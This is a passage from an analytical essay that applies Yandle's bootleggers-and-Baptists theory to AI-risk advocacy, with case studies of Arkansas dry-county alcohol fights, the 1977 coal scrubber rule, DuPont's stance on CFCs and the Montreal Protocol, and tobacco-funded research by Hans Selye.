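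Alexander still defends that plan as a fallback. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum who counts Alexander among his heroes, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) by comparing the plan with an openly nationalistic call for America to dominate AI. He wrote that the nationalistic call is domineering and Alexander's plan is careful and well-meant, but that they are "functionally" nearly identical, because in both the good side builds powerful AI as fast as it can to stay ahead of the bad side. Buterin never questions Alexander's sincerity in the comparison, and his objection does not depend on whether Alexander is sincere.

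## Arkansas liquor stores and churches

Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists assumes that the people who give warnings are sincere, which defenders of the AI companies spend much of their effort proving. Yandle, an economist, joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 and reviewed regulations proposed by other federal agencies. He expected to teach ignorant regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983), he recalls that many of them already knew quite a bit, and that people from the regulated industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule.

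His explanation takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the closures removed their legal competition. Officials were content too, because a flat ban is easy to administer.

Yandle stated the theory more precisely sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999). It holds that social regulation, such as health, safety and environmental rules, lasts when two very different groups demand it. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. Neither moral argument nor money is enough alone. Yandle called the theory a footnote to the work of Stigler and Peltzman.

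The bootlegger cares about the details of a rule, while the Baptist may care mostly about the principle. A Baptist might welcome a ban on drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would hate it because he needs people to keep drinking and only wants the legal shops shut. Yandle found the same pattern in environmental law, where rules often set stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones. His favourite example was the requirement for scrubbers at new coal-fired power stations. He also described the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had to stop logging on 320,000 acres to protect the northern spotted owl. The same campaign closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser's profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81 per cent, to $86.6 million. The company employed biologists to look for owls on land it did not own.

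Baptists also help to police the rule by complaining when a bar opens on a Sunday, which a bootlegger can't easily do.

This arrangement works best if the Baptists are sincere and independent. Legislators would give less weight to a hired spokesman, who would also have to be paid to watch the bars. The reply that AI risk arguments originated independently therefore grants a premise to any critic who relies on this theory, as the investor Marc Andreessen did when he applied it to AI in 2023. The critic still has to identify the bootleggers and show what they did.

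### Paying the Baptists

If honest allies are so useful, a bootlegger might benefit from paying for their campaign. Jason Shogren modelled this decision in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* (1990). Bootleggers and Baptists lobby for the same rule, but the bootleggers do so for "rent", economists' word for income that comes from a favourable rule rather than a better product. Shogren showed that the bootleggers' best subsidy to the Baptists is greater than zero unless a certain set of conditions holds.

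A simplified version, which is not Shogren's own algebra, shows why. Let the rule be worth $V$ to the bootleggers, and let its chance of passing be $P(x, y)$, where $x$ is what they spend on their own lobbying and $y$ is the amount of lobbying the Baptists do. A subsidy $s$ changes the Baptists' effort to $y(s)$. The bootleggers want to maximise

$$V\,P(x, y(s)) - x - s.$$

The bootleggers should spend on their own lobbyists until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar, so that $V P_x = 1$. They should also give something to the Baptists if the first dollar of subsidy brings in more than a dollar, or $V P_y\, y'(0) > 1$. Suppose the rule is worth $1 million to the bootleggers. Another $1,000 for their lobbyist raises its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $1,000, so they break even. The same $1,000 given to a church raises the chance by three tenths of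 a point, which is worth $3,000.

The subsidy is a form of industrial selection, with preachers in place of scientists. It would not be worth the money if the church cut its own spending by $1,000 in response, or if news of the gift made people stop trusting the pastor. But when the subsidy does benefit the firm, it creates what Shogren calls a "moral smoke screen". Observers count the church's campaign money as public-spirited, so they underestimate how much firms spend in pursuit of rent.

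Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, sorted these alliances into four kinds in a 2014 book. In a coordinated alliance, the most open kind, a politician brings the two sides together. Sloboda's review *Bootleggers and Baptists* (2017) gives the example of President Clinton, who assembled housing firms and campaigners for home ownership to press for changes in lending standards. In a cooperative alliance, the bootleggers support the Baptist groups directly, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015). In a noncooperative alliance, both sides pursue the same goal separately. A covert alliance can work without Baptists because the bootleggers borrow their language, as when manufacturers argue for limits on imports by saying this would protect shoppers from shoddy foreign goods.

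The independent origin of AI risk arguments answers only the accusation of a covert alliance, because the other three kinds of alliance require sincere campaigners from outside the industry.

### The 38 per cent rule

Most applications of the theory infer the bootleggers' role from who gained. Jeremy Horpedahl, an economist then at the University of Central Arkansas, could look it up in Arkansas, where each county decides whether to allow alcohol sales and campaign committees must report their donors to the state's ethics commission. His paper *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* uses these reports and news stories to trace who fought legalisation in "dry" counties, where sales are illegal.

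The Baptists in his study are churches of many denominations, and the bootleggers are legal liquor stores in "wet" counties whose customers include people from neighbouring dry counties. Mary Jackson ran one such store in Possum Grape and for decades had no competition nearby. She told a reporter that she feared what would happen if the local bans ended (*A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). *A Spirited Revolution* (Harper, 2016) mentions another store that got as much as 65 per cent of its business from the dry counties around it.

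People still drink in dry counties, as Yandle's point about details would suggest. Residents can drive over the county line to buy a bottle. Restaurants can serve alcohol if they register as private clubs, and by 2014 all but six of the state's 75 counties had such clubs. But a club in a dry county could not buy from a wholesaler, so it paid retail prices at a store in a wet one. Harper cites an owner who spent $250,000 a year this way for one restaurant. Stores in wet counties therefore gained more from the ban than they would have from a successful campaign for sobriety.

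To put legalisation to a vote, campaigners need signatures from 38 per cent of the county's registered voters. The threshold was 15 per cent from 1942 until 1985, when legislators doubled it, and they raised it again in 1993. The sponsor of the 1993 law said that frequent alcohol elections were dividing communities. Harper traces the law to a 1986 vote in Conway County, where a proposal to turn the wet county dry failed by 33 votes. A former head of the state's alcohol agency thought that legislators had set the threshold so high to protect dry counties and the stores on their borders. If Harper is right, legislators raised the threshold because the churches had nearly won a vote, and it later became the churches' best defence against legalisation.

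The threshold is so high that a petition usually needs more signatures than the measure needs votes to pass. If a county has $N$ registered voters and a fraction $t$ of them turn out, a measure needs just over $tN/2$ votes. The petition needs $0.38N$ signatures, which is the larger number whenever turnout is below 76 per cent. Saline County had 66,398 registered voters in 2012, so a petition needed 25,231 signatures. That year 39,178 people voted, so 19,590 votes would have been a majority.

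Horpedahl counts 21 countywide attempts at legalisation since 1993 in *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight*. Ten gathered enough signatures to reach the ballot, and all ten passed, even though some people sign a petition only because they think the public should have a say, and some who sign never vote. An opponent who waits for the election and buys advertisements has therefore almost certainly lost already. The winning tactic is to hire lawyers and get signatures thrown out.

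### Sharp County in 2008 and 2012

The churches of Marion County formed a committee a month before the 2006 vote, raised less than $2,000, spent most of it on signs and newspaper advertisements, and lost. Two years later, campaigners in Sharp County, on the Missouri border, collected signatures for a similar vote, and this time two committees opposed them.

Horpedahl gives the figures in an article for the Cato Institute. The Committee to Keep Sharp County Dry raised just over $18,000, about $17,000 of it directly from churches. The Committee to Oppose Alcohol in Sharp County raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from liquor and beer distributors in Missouri. It told the ethics commission that its purpose was to "disqualify" the question from the ballot. Together the two committees spent 94.5 per cent of their budgets on legal fees.

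The petition's opponents won in court. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's ruling in *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008), the petition needed 4,369 signatures, and the county clerk had certified 4,620. The trial judge struck out 461, which left the petition 210 short. Of these, 238 were on pages where one person had signed for several people, 222 were struck because a canvasser had signed her sworn statements before taking them to the notary, and one was struck because a husband had signed for his wife. The Supreme Court upheld the decision on 16 October, less than three weeks before the election.

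The two sides did not work together in any obvious way. Each group brought its own suit, and the judge joined the two. The church group disliked this. One of its members told a newspaper that taking money from alcohol interests had always been "out of the question", and there is no reason to doubt him. Shogren's model suggests one reason the stores might form their own committee instead of funding the churches: a church known to take liquor money would lose some of the authority that made it useful.

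In 2012 campaigners tried again, and Sharp County voted to allow alcohol sales. The liquor stores formed no committee. The churches raised about $11,000 and spent more than three quarters of it on advertising and none on lawyers.

The same county, with churches on the same side, kept its ban when liquor sellers helped fund the fight and lost it when they did not. Politics doesn't usually provide a closer comparison, but this one is not well controlled, because the tactic changed along with the money. In 2008 all but about $4,000 of the combined budget went on lawyers, so the churches must have spent roughly $14,000 or more of their own money on the case. They knew how to sue and could have tried again in 2012 on a smaller budget. Perhaps they thought they couldn't afford it, or perhaps the petitioners had taken more care with the notary and there was nothing to sue over.

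The defects in the 2008 petition were also real, and the churches might have exposed them in a cheaper lawsuit and won without the stores. That autumn, the Arkansas Supreme Court also threw out a petition from Clark County in *Mays v. Cole* (2008), so careless petitions were not unique to Sharp County.

Nobody has explained why the stores stayed away in 2012. Horpedahl concludes that they must no longer have thought the fight was worth the money, but leaves the reason to future research. If they stayed away because they could see that legalisation was going to win, their absence did not cause its victory.

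### The other counties

The wider record is better evidence than Sharp County alone. Petitions failed in seven counties in 2014 and 2016, twice in one of them, and almost all of those counties had an identifiable group funded by liquor sellers. These groups raised $119,900 in Craighead County, $280,000 in Faulkner County and more than $300,000 in Johnson County. By contrast, of the 11 counties that legalised sales between 2006 and 2020, only Saline faced a large liquor-funded campaign. Opponents there had $157,500, while supporters had more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart, which wanted to sell alcohol itself.

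The churches often gave no money in these fights, but they spoke publicly for the opposition. In Craighead County in 2014, stores in two neighbouring counties supplied all the money for the registered opposition committees, which had names like "Local Citizens for Safety and Prosperity". The local television station interviewed Bobby Hester of the Arkansas Family Coalition, a religious group, who called the people gathering signatures "greedy carpet baggers". A month later he was the only person the station quoted on the subject. In Faulkner County the newspaper interviewed the president of the local Baptist college, who was also a pastor. Neither outlet's coverage mentioned the liquor stores' donations.

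Some pastors were open about the alliance. One in Jacksonville could not raise enough money from churches, so he turned to nearby liquor stores, which he said "were honest with me, and I was honest with them". His alliance was cooperative in Smith and Yandle's sense, while the one in Craighead County looks noncooperative, with each side doing what it does best. Hester was sincere, but a Craighead County viewer who knew that would still not have known who was paying for the campaign.

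These figures show that petitions seldom failed unless liquor sellers spent money against them. They do not show that the spending alone caused the failures, because stores chose where to spend. A dry county surrounded by other dry counties has no stores just across its border with much to lose, and it may differ from the rest in other ways. Stores may also prefer to fight where they expect to win. With about twenty attempts in one state, these possibilities are hard to separate.

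The evidence is even weaker for the other half of the theory, that bootleggers need Baptists. Horpedahl found religious opposition almost everywhere he found liquor money, though details were lacking for two counties. With no clear case of stores fighting alone, we can't tell how they would have done without religious allies. A judge counting valid signatures doesn't need a moral reason to reject an invalid one. Pastors may have persuaded people not to sign. One posted the names of everyone who had signed a petition in Boone County in 2010, but the petition succeeded anyway.

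A statewide vote in 2014 is a better test of persuasion, because the question had already reached the ballot. The proposal, which would have legalised alcohol sales in every county, lost. Opponents raised over $2.4 million and supporters about $600,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Alcoholic Beverage Initiative (2014)*. Liquor stores donated heavily to Citizens for Local Rights, an opposing committee that argued each community should decide for itself. Harper objects that stores outside a county were using their money to stop its residents from voting at all.

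The churches' concern had a basis, since alcohol contributes to disease, car crashes and crime. But banning sales in one county may not reduce these harms when the next county has a store on the border. Even if the concern was entirely right, the ban could do little except move the shops, and Carpenter's test applies to the ban rather than the concern behind it.

### A theory that fits too much

Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and he used to compare them to termites. The main complaint about the theory is that anyone who looks for the two groups will find them, because almost every regulation benefits some firm and has a moral argument in its favour. Yandle's own examples stretch the terms a long way. In his account of the Kyoto climate treaty, the American agriculture secretary takes on the role of a Baptist and the European Union becomes a bootlegger.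 Richard McKenzie, a colleague who heard the idea in its early days, recalls in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (Boudreaux and Meiners, 2020) that people kept asking what was wrong with it, because it seemed "too neat and settled".

There is a risk of treating the theory itself as evidence that bootleggers influenced a law. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites a study that found little change in fatal road accidents in states that repealed their bans on Sunday sales. It then says that Yandle's theory reveals the bootleggers' influence behind a law that would otherwise seem ineffective and outdated. But a useless law can survive without any influence from bootleggers, because nobody bothers to repeal it or because churchgoers like a quiet Sunday. Yandle himself offered another reason in 1983: regulators prefer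 simple rules because they are cheap to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

The theory does make predictions that could fail. Moral campaigns should rarely produce lasting rules unless someone who benefits helps pay for them. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* quotes Smith and Yandle, who compare campaigns without such backing to "a sailboat without a breeze". Businesses should lose interest in a rule once it stops being profitable for them, even if they have praised its purpose. They should also resist versions of the rule that would serve the moral purpose better but earn them less. A liquor store that campaigned for a ban on drinking would be a serious problem for the theory. So would several counties where churches kept the ban in place on their own for years, despite well-organised petitions to end it.

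Arkansas's earlier history may contain such a run. Before 1915 the law required local votes on alcohol every two years, without a petition, and 66 of the state's 75 counties were already dry by the time the whole state went dry. With so few wet counties left, legal stores on their borders can hardly have paid for all those victories. Illegal sellers might have helped, but they filed no disclosure reports that would show it. Or churches may have been able to win without a rich ally when nobody had to hire a lawyer to get or stop a vote.

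## Power-plant scrubbers and the ban on CFCs

Two environmental campaigns of the 1970s began with people who had nothing to sell and later won the support of companies with a commercial interest. The campaign against sulphur from coal-fired power stations led to a 1977 American law that made every new coal plant install expensive cleaning equipment, even where switching to cleaner coal would have been cheaper. The campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty that has put the ozone layer on course to recover.

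### How the scrubber rule helped dirty coal

Coal contains sulphur, which burns to form sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes the gas by passing the smoke through a slurry of lime or limestone, which reacts with the sulphur oxides, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* explains. A power company can also cut its sulphur emissions by burning low-sulphur coal. In the 1970s the mines of the Midwest and northern Appalachia produced mostly high-sulphur coal, while the big new surface mines of Wyoming and Montana produced low-sulphur coal.

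The Clean Air Act of 1970 left power companies free to choose between the two methods. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for new plants on the proven "best system of emission reduction" (quoted in a teaching case from MIT OpenCourseWare), taking cost into account. In 1971 the EPA set a ceiling of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the coal. The 1977 amendments also required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise give off, however clean the coal was. In 1979 the EPA set that percentage at 90, or 70 if removing 70 percent brought emissions below 0.6 pounds per million units.

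Suppose western coal gives off 1 pound of sulphur dioxide per million units of heat and eastern coal gives off 6 pounds. Under the 1971 ceiling, a plant burning western coal needed no scrubber, while a plant burning eastern coal had to remove 80 per cent of its sulphur dioxide. Under the 1979 standard, the western-coal plant had to remove 70 per cent and the eastern-coal plant 90 per cent, so both needed a scrubber.

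This changed which coal was cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that a power company in Ohio pays $6 a ton more for western coal because of the rail freight, and that a scrubber costs $10 per ton of eastern coal or $8 per ton of western coal. Before 1977 only the eastern coal needed a scrubber, so western coal cost an extra $6 and eastern coal an extra $10, and the company bought western. Afterwards both needed scrubbers, so the extra costs were $14 and $10, and it bought eastern. The law left the cost of using eastern coal unchanged but removed the saving on scrubbers that had made western coal worth the freight.

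The United Mine Workers, whose members worked mostly in eastern mines, supported mandatory scrubbing, as did eastern coal producers and most environmental groups. The environmental groups did so because they wanted to protect the clear air of the West and disliked strip mining there. President Carter also planned to move power stations from oil to coal. Three weeks before Congress finished the bill, EPA (1977) argued in a press release that scrubbers were the only widely available process that could remove most of the sulphur dioxide this would produce. In Yandle's account, the losers included western miners and people who paid electricity bills.

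Power companies had fought the scrubber for years. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, Donald Cook, the head of American Electric Power, spent $3.5 million on full-page advertisements attacking it, some so misleading that two senior federal officials protested publicly.

### Ackerman and Hassler's case, and later work

Ackerman and Hassler (1981) gave the episode its standard interpretation in *Clean coal/dirty air*, whose subtitle calls the Clean Air Act a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". They argued that Congress had committed the public to spending tens of billions of dollars on environmental goals that other methods could have reached sooner and for less.

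They also argued that the rule could make the air worse. It applied only to new plants, and old ones could go on emitting far more. *Political Pollution*, Reason's review of the book, summarises their argument that power companies would delay building expensive new plants and run the old ones for longer, raising emissions in some of the dirtiest parts of the country.

In the earlier example, an old plant that burns eastern coal without a scrubber emits 6 pounds per million units of heat. A new plant emits 1 pound if it burns western coal without a scrubber, and 0.6 if it burns eastern coal with one, so the scrubber saves 0.4 pounds. But if the company runs the old plant for another year because the scrubber is expensive, it emits 5 pounds more that year than a new plant burning western coal would have. The scrubber would take twelve and a half years to make up for that one year of delay.

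Later research has given this part of their case mixed support. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue tested it in 1993 with data from 44 power companies for 1969 to 1983. They found that tougher rules for new plants slowed the replacement of old ones, but they did not find a statistically significant rise in total emissions as a result. However, their data end before many plants built under the 1979 standard had opened. *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal*, in Issues in Science and Technology, chiefly blames the exemption for old plants, which let them go on burning cheap, dirty coal for decades. On that view, a scrubber rule that covered every plant might have been expensive but would have cleaned the air.

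Others have questioned how much choice the EPA had. Ackerman and Hassler thought the agency could have read the 1977 law as allowing new plants to meet the standard by burning untreated low-sulphur coal. Even the power companies that challenged the 1979 standard in court as too strict did not argue for this reading.

Environmental groups challenged the same standard as too lax, and their complaint fits Yandle's theory better than anything in the original vote. The EPA had considered lowering the ceiling from 1.2 pounds to 0.55. Coal producers objected that much eastern coal would then be unusable even with a scrubber. The eastern coal in the example would have narrowly missed the lower limit, since removing 90 per cent of its 6 pounds leaves 0.6. The producers' lobbyists and Robert Byrd, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia, met EPA officials, and the agency kept the 1.2-pound ceiling.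 The Environmental Defense Fund called the lobbying an "ex parte blitz", but the court upheld the standard in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). An article in *Ecology Law Quarterly* was titled *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS* (NSPS are the standards for new plants). The producers had sided with environmentalists on equipment that kept their coal in use, but opposed them on a limit that would have cut more sulphur at the producers' expense.

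Carpenter's standard of proof would require showing that the coal producers caused the original rule, which is harder. Environmental groups wanted scrubbers anyway, and Congress might have listened to them. The rule's cost is easier to establish, because Congress later tried a different approach. In 1990 it capped the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit nationwide and let companies switch to cleaner coal, install scrubbers or buy permits from one another, as the Institute for Energy Research describes. Many companies switched coal, which the 1977 law had made pointless for new plants. The new law also changed what engineers worked on. In a 2003 study of scrubber patents, the economist David Popp found that inventions before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, but only later inventions made them better at removing sulphur.

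### The science of CFCs and DuPont's resistance

CFCs seemed to be ideal industrial chemicals because they were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Their stability turned out to be the problem. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. In a 1974 paper in *Nature* they proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation:

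$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, had over half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's response to the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory, and DuPont asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman said that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. But DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant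 threat to health or the environment.

Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC sprays, and other customers of the CFC producers followed. The federal government then banned most CFC aerosols. European governments did not, so European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans while DuPont and the other American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. The American producers now had more factories than they needed, and they could not raise their inflation-adjusted prices for more than a decade.

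In the early 1980s the scientific case against CFCs appeared to weaken. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1983 it had cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes, saying that customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, argues that the company stopped because Ronald Reagan's election had removed the threat of regulation. Both explanations could be true, since customers had no reason to pay more unless a regulator made them. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont defended its earlier preference for waiting by arguing that the theory predicted only gradual losses and that measurements had found no lasting change in global ozone.

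### DuPont's change of position, 1986 to 1988

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted such a loss, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump".

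In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its current level, and in September the company announced that it supported an international limit. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but still said the science did not justify immediate reductions.

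The second step came in March 1988. On the 4th, Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

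DuPont said it had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company representative, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision. The timing partly supports him, because the report is the obvious explanation for such a large change between the 4th and the end of the month. McFarland had also been the panel's only member from industry, so the company understood the evidence well. But science explains the first step less well. In 1986 nobody knew what had caused the Antarctic hole, and Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions like those the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had published the year before. Their figures for CFC production were new, however, and showed that growth in refrigeration and foam had more than made up for the aerosol ban.

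Another explanation is that DuPont feared the United States would again act alone. The aerosol ban had shown what this could cost. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted first, and the EPA was saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. The Natural Resources Defense Council had already sued the agency to force a decision. As Scott Barrett reports in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the EPA estimated that acting alone would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. A treaty would bind DuPont's European rivals as well. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the company's support depended on assurances that no provision would give those rivals an advantage.

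The least flattering explanation is that DuPont wanted a market for substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. DuPont later planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes. At five times the price, these would have brought in up to twice the revenue of meeting all of that demand with CFCs. Profit would not have doubled, because substitutes cost more to make, but the handful of large companies with the engineering skill to make them could expect better margins than CFCs offered. No customer would pay such prices while CFCs were still on sale, so a ban would create the market for substitutes. It would also end the CFC sales of small producers, especially in developing countries.

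European producers' suspicion that DuPont had already made a breakthrough seems to have been wrong, or at least exaggerated. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that the most promising substitute, 134a, still faced at least five years of safety tests. Steed told the newspaper that there were no guarantees, and the second-largest American producer, Allied-Signal, was testing substitutes too. The basic patents on CFCs dated from around 1930 and had run out decades before the ban, which contradicts the popular story that DuPont supported it because its patents were expiring.

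DuPont's later conduct also only partly fits the commercial explanation. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the American phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such industry predictions. A company with substitutes ready to sell would have welcomed an earlier date. In 1991, after new measurements and more progress on substitutes, DuPont executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

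Fear of American rules and hope of a better business probably explain most of what DuPont did in 1986, and the Trends Panel explains why it went further in that week of 1988. The second decision cost DuPont little, since it had already committed itself to substitutes and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The decision is therefore weak evidence of concern for the ozone layer. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs also wanted the company to announce first so that it would get most of the credit.

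### What happened to the ozone layer

The evidence grew stronger almost as soon as governments had signed the treaty. Research aircraft flying over Antarctica in 1987 found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, which linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In London in 1990, governments tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

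The official scientific assessment of ozone depletion appears every four years. Only the executive summary of the 2026 edition is out so far, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency. The latest full edition, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to their policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

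The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, an unusually strong ring of polar winds made the hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) still considers recovery on track, and quotes a scientist who estimates that the hole would have been 1 million to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

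But the treaty still lets factories use some ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 per cent of production, compared with 0.5 per cent in their reference case, and estimate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Many of the substitutes have caused a different problem. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which include 134a, contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

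### Why one rule worked better

Both causes had independent origins, sincere supporters and a sound concern, since sulphur dioxide is as real a danger as chlorine in the stratosphere. None of these shared features can explain the difference between the two rules.

The demands each rule made on companies and their customers explain much more. The Montreal Protocol limited the quantity of harmful chemicals and let users decide how to manage without them. Electronics manufacturers had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, and DuPont hoped to sell them a replacement. Instead they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Under the 1977 law, a power company could not satisfy the rule for a new plant by buying cleaner coal, which would have hurt eastern mines. The protocol also covered chemicals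 from existing factories, while the scrubber requirement applied only to new power plants.

If Molina and Rowland had been wrong and CFCs were harmless, even a well-designed limit on them would have been a waste. DuPont could have sold the same substitutes at the same high prices, and customers would have got nothing for the extra money. Because DuPont's profits would have been the same either way, only measurements of the atmosphere could show whether the treaty was worth its cost, and the decisive ones came after governments had signed. Someone who opposed the treaty in 1987 because DuPont stood to gain would have been wrong about the treaty, even though DuPont did stand to gain.

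Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations came to have a pervasive, even "hegemonic", influence over ozone policy. DuPont's setbacks after 1988 suggest that its influence had limits. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits that companies would make as CFCs became scarce. Environmental groups had welcomed DuPont's support for ending CFCs, but they then opposed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the family of substitutes with which DuPont had hoped to meet 40 per cent of demand. HCFCs still contain chlorine and do some damage to ozone. DuPont urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that industry could do without them in the near term, and warned that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment in substitutes and prolong the use of CFCs. It may have been right that some industries needed HCFCs for a while, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. Congress restricted them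 anyway, and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production.

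## Tobacco companies and the scientists they funded

DuPont helped to pay for academic research on CFCs, and the results eventually went against the company. American cigarette companies benefited more from the research they funded, partly because they chose the recipients carefully. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund science that would keep the link between smoking and disease in doubt. Some of the money went to researchers who studied other causes of the same diseases.

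Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute was one of the scientists tobacco companies funded. His research showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, explain that the companies valued this research because the more people heard about other causes of lung cancer, the easier it was to obscure the part that cigarettes played. Hueper's findings would have served this purpose even if he had never thought about tobacco. Proof that he reached them honestly would not explain why the companies wanted them publicized.

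### Hans Selye before and after the money

Hans Selye, an endocrinologist in Montreal, is a better-known and less innocent case. He exposed rats to cold, hunger and forced exercise, then killed them and examined their organs. He found much the same damage each time, including enlarged adrenal glands and stomach ulcers. He described the pattern in a letter to *Nature* in 1936 and later argued that prolonged stress causes disease. Vice's *The ‘Father of Stress’ Was a Tobacco Industry Shill* (2017) dates his relationship with the industry to 1958, when he asked the American Tobacco Company for funding and it refused. His theory was 22 years old by then, so it easily meets the origin reply's standard for independence.

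The companies liked the theory because, if stress caused heart disease and cancer, cigarettes might not. Selye had his own reason to help them. According to The Rheumatologist, he believed that people could counteract stress with another activity, which he called "deviation", and he counted smoking as an acceptable form of it.

In 1959 a lawyer defending tobacco companies against liability suits enlisted Selye to argue that a correlation between smoking and cancer did not prove causation. In 1966 Selye wrote a report for industry lawyers for $2,000. At the height of the relationship, the Council for Tobacco Research paid him $50,000 a year for three years. He asked R.J. Reynolds for another $50,000 in 1977, but the company turned him down.

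Petticrew and Lee (2011), in *The "father of stress" meets "big tobacco"*, found in the tobacco industry's internal documents that it had used Hans Selye's research in litigation to argue that smoking did not cause heart disease or cancer. Selye also testified against anti-smoking legislation before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1969, and Philip Morris quoted him in Sweden to oppose health warnings on packets. In 1977 he appeared in an industry promotional film with the psychologist Hans Eysenck. The film's message was that "a controversy exists" over whether smoking causes cancer, according to a description quoted in Mind Hacks' *the concept of stress sponsored by big tobacco* (2014).

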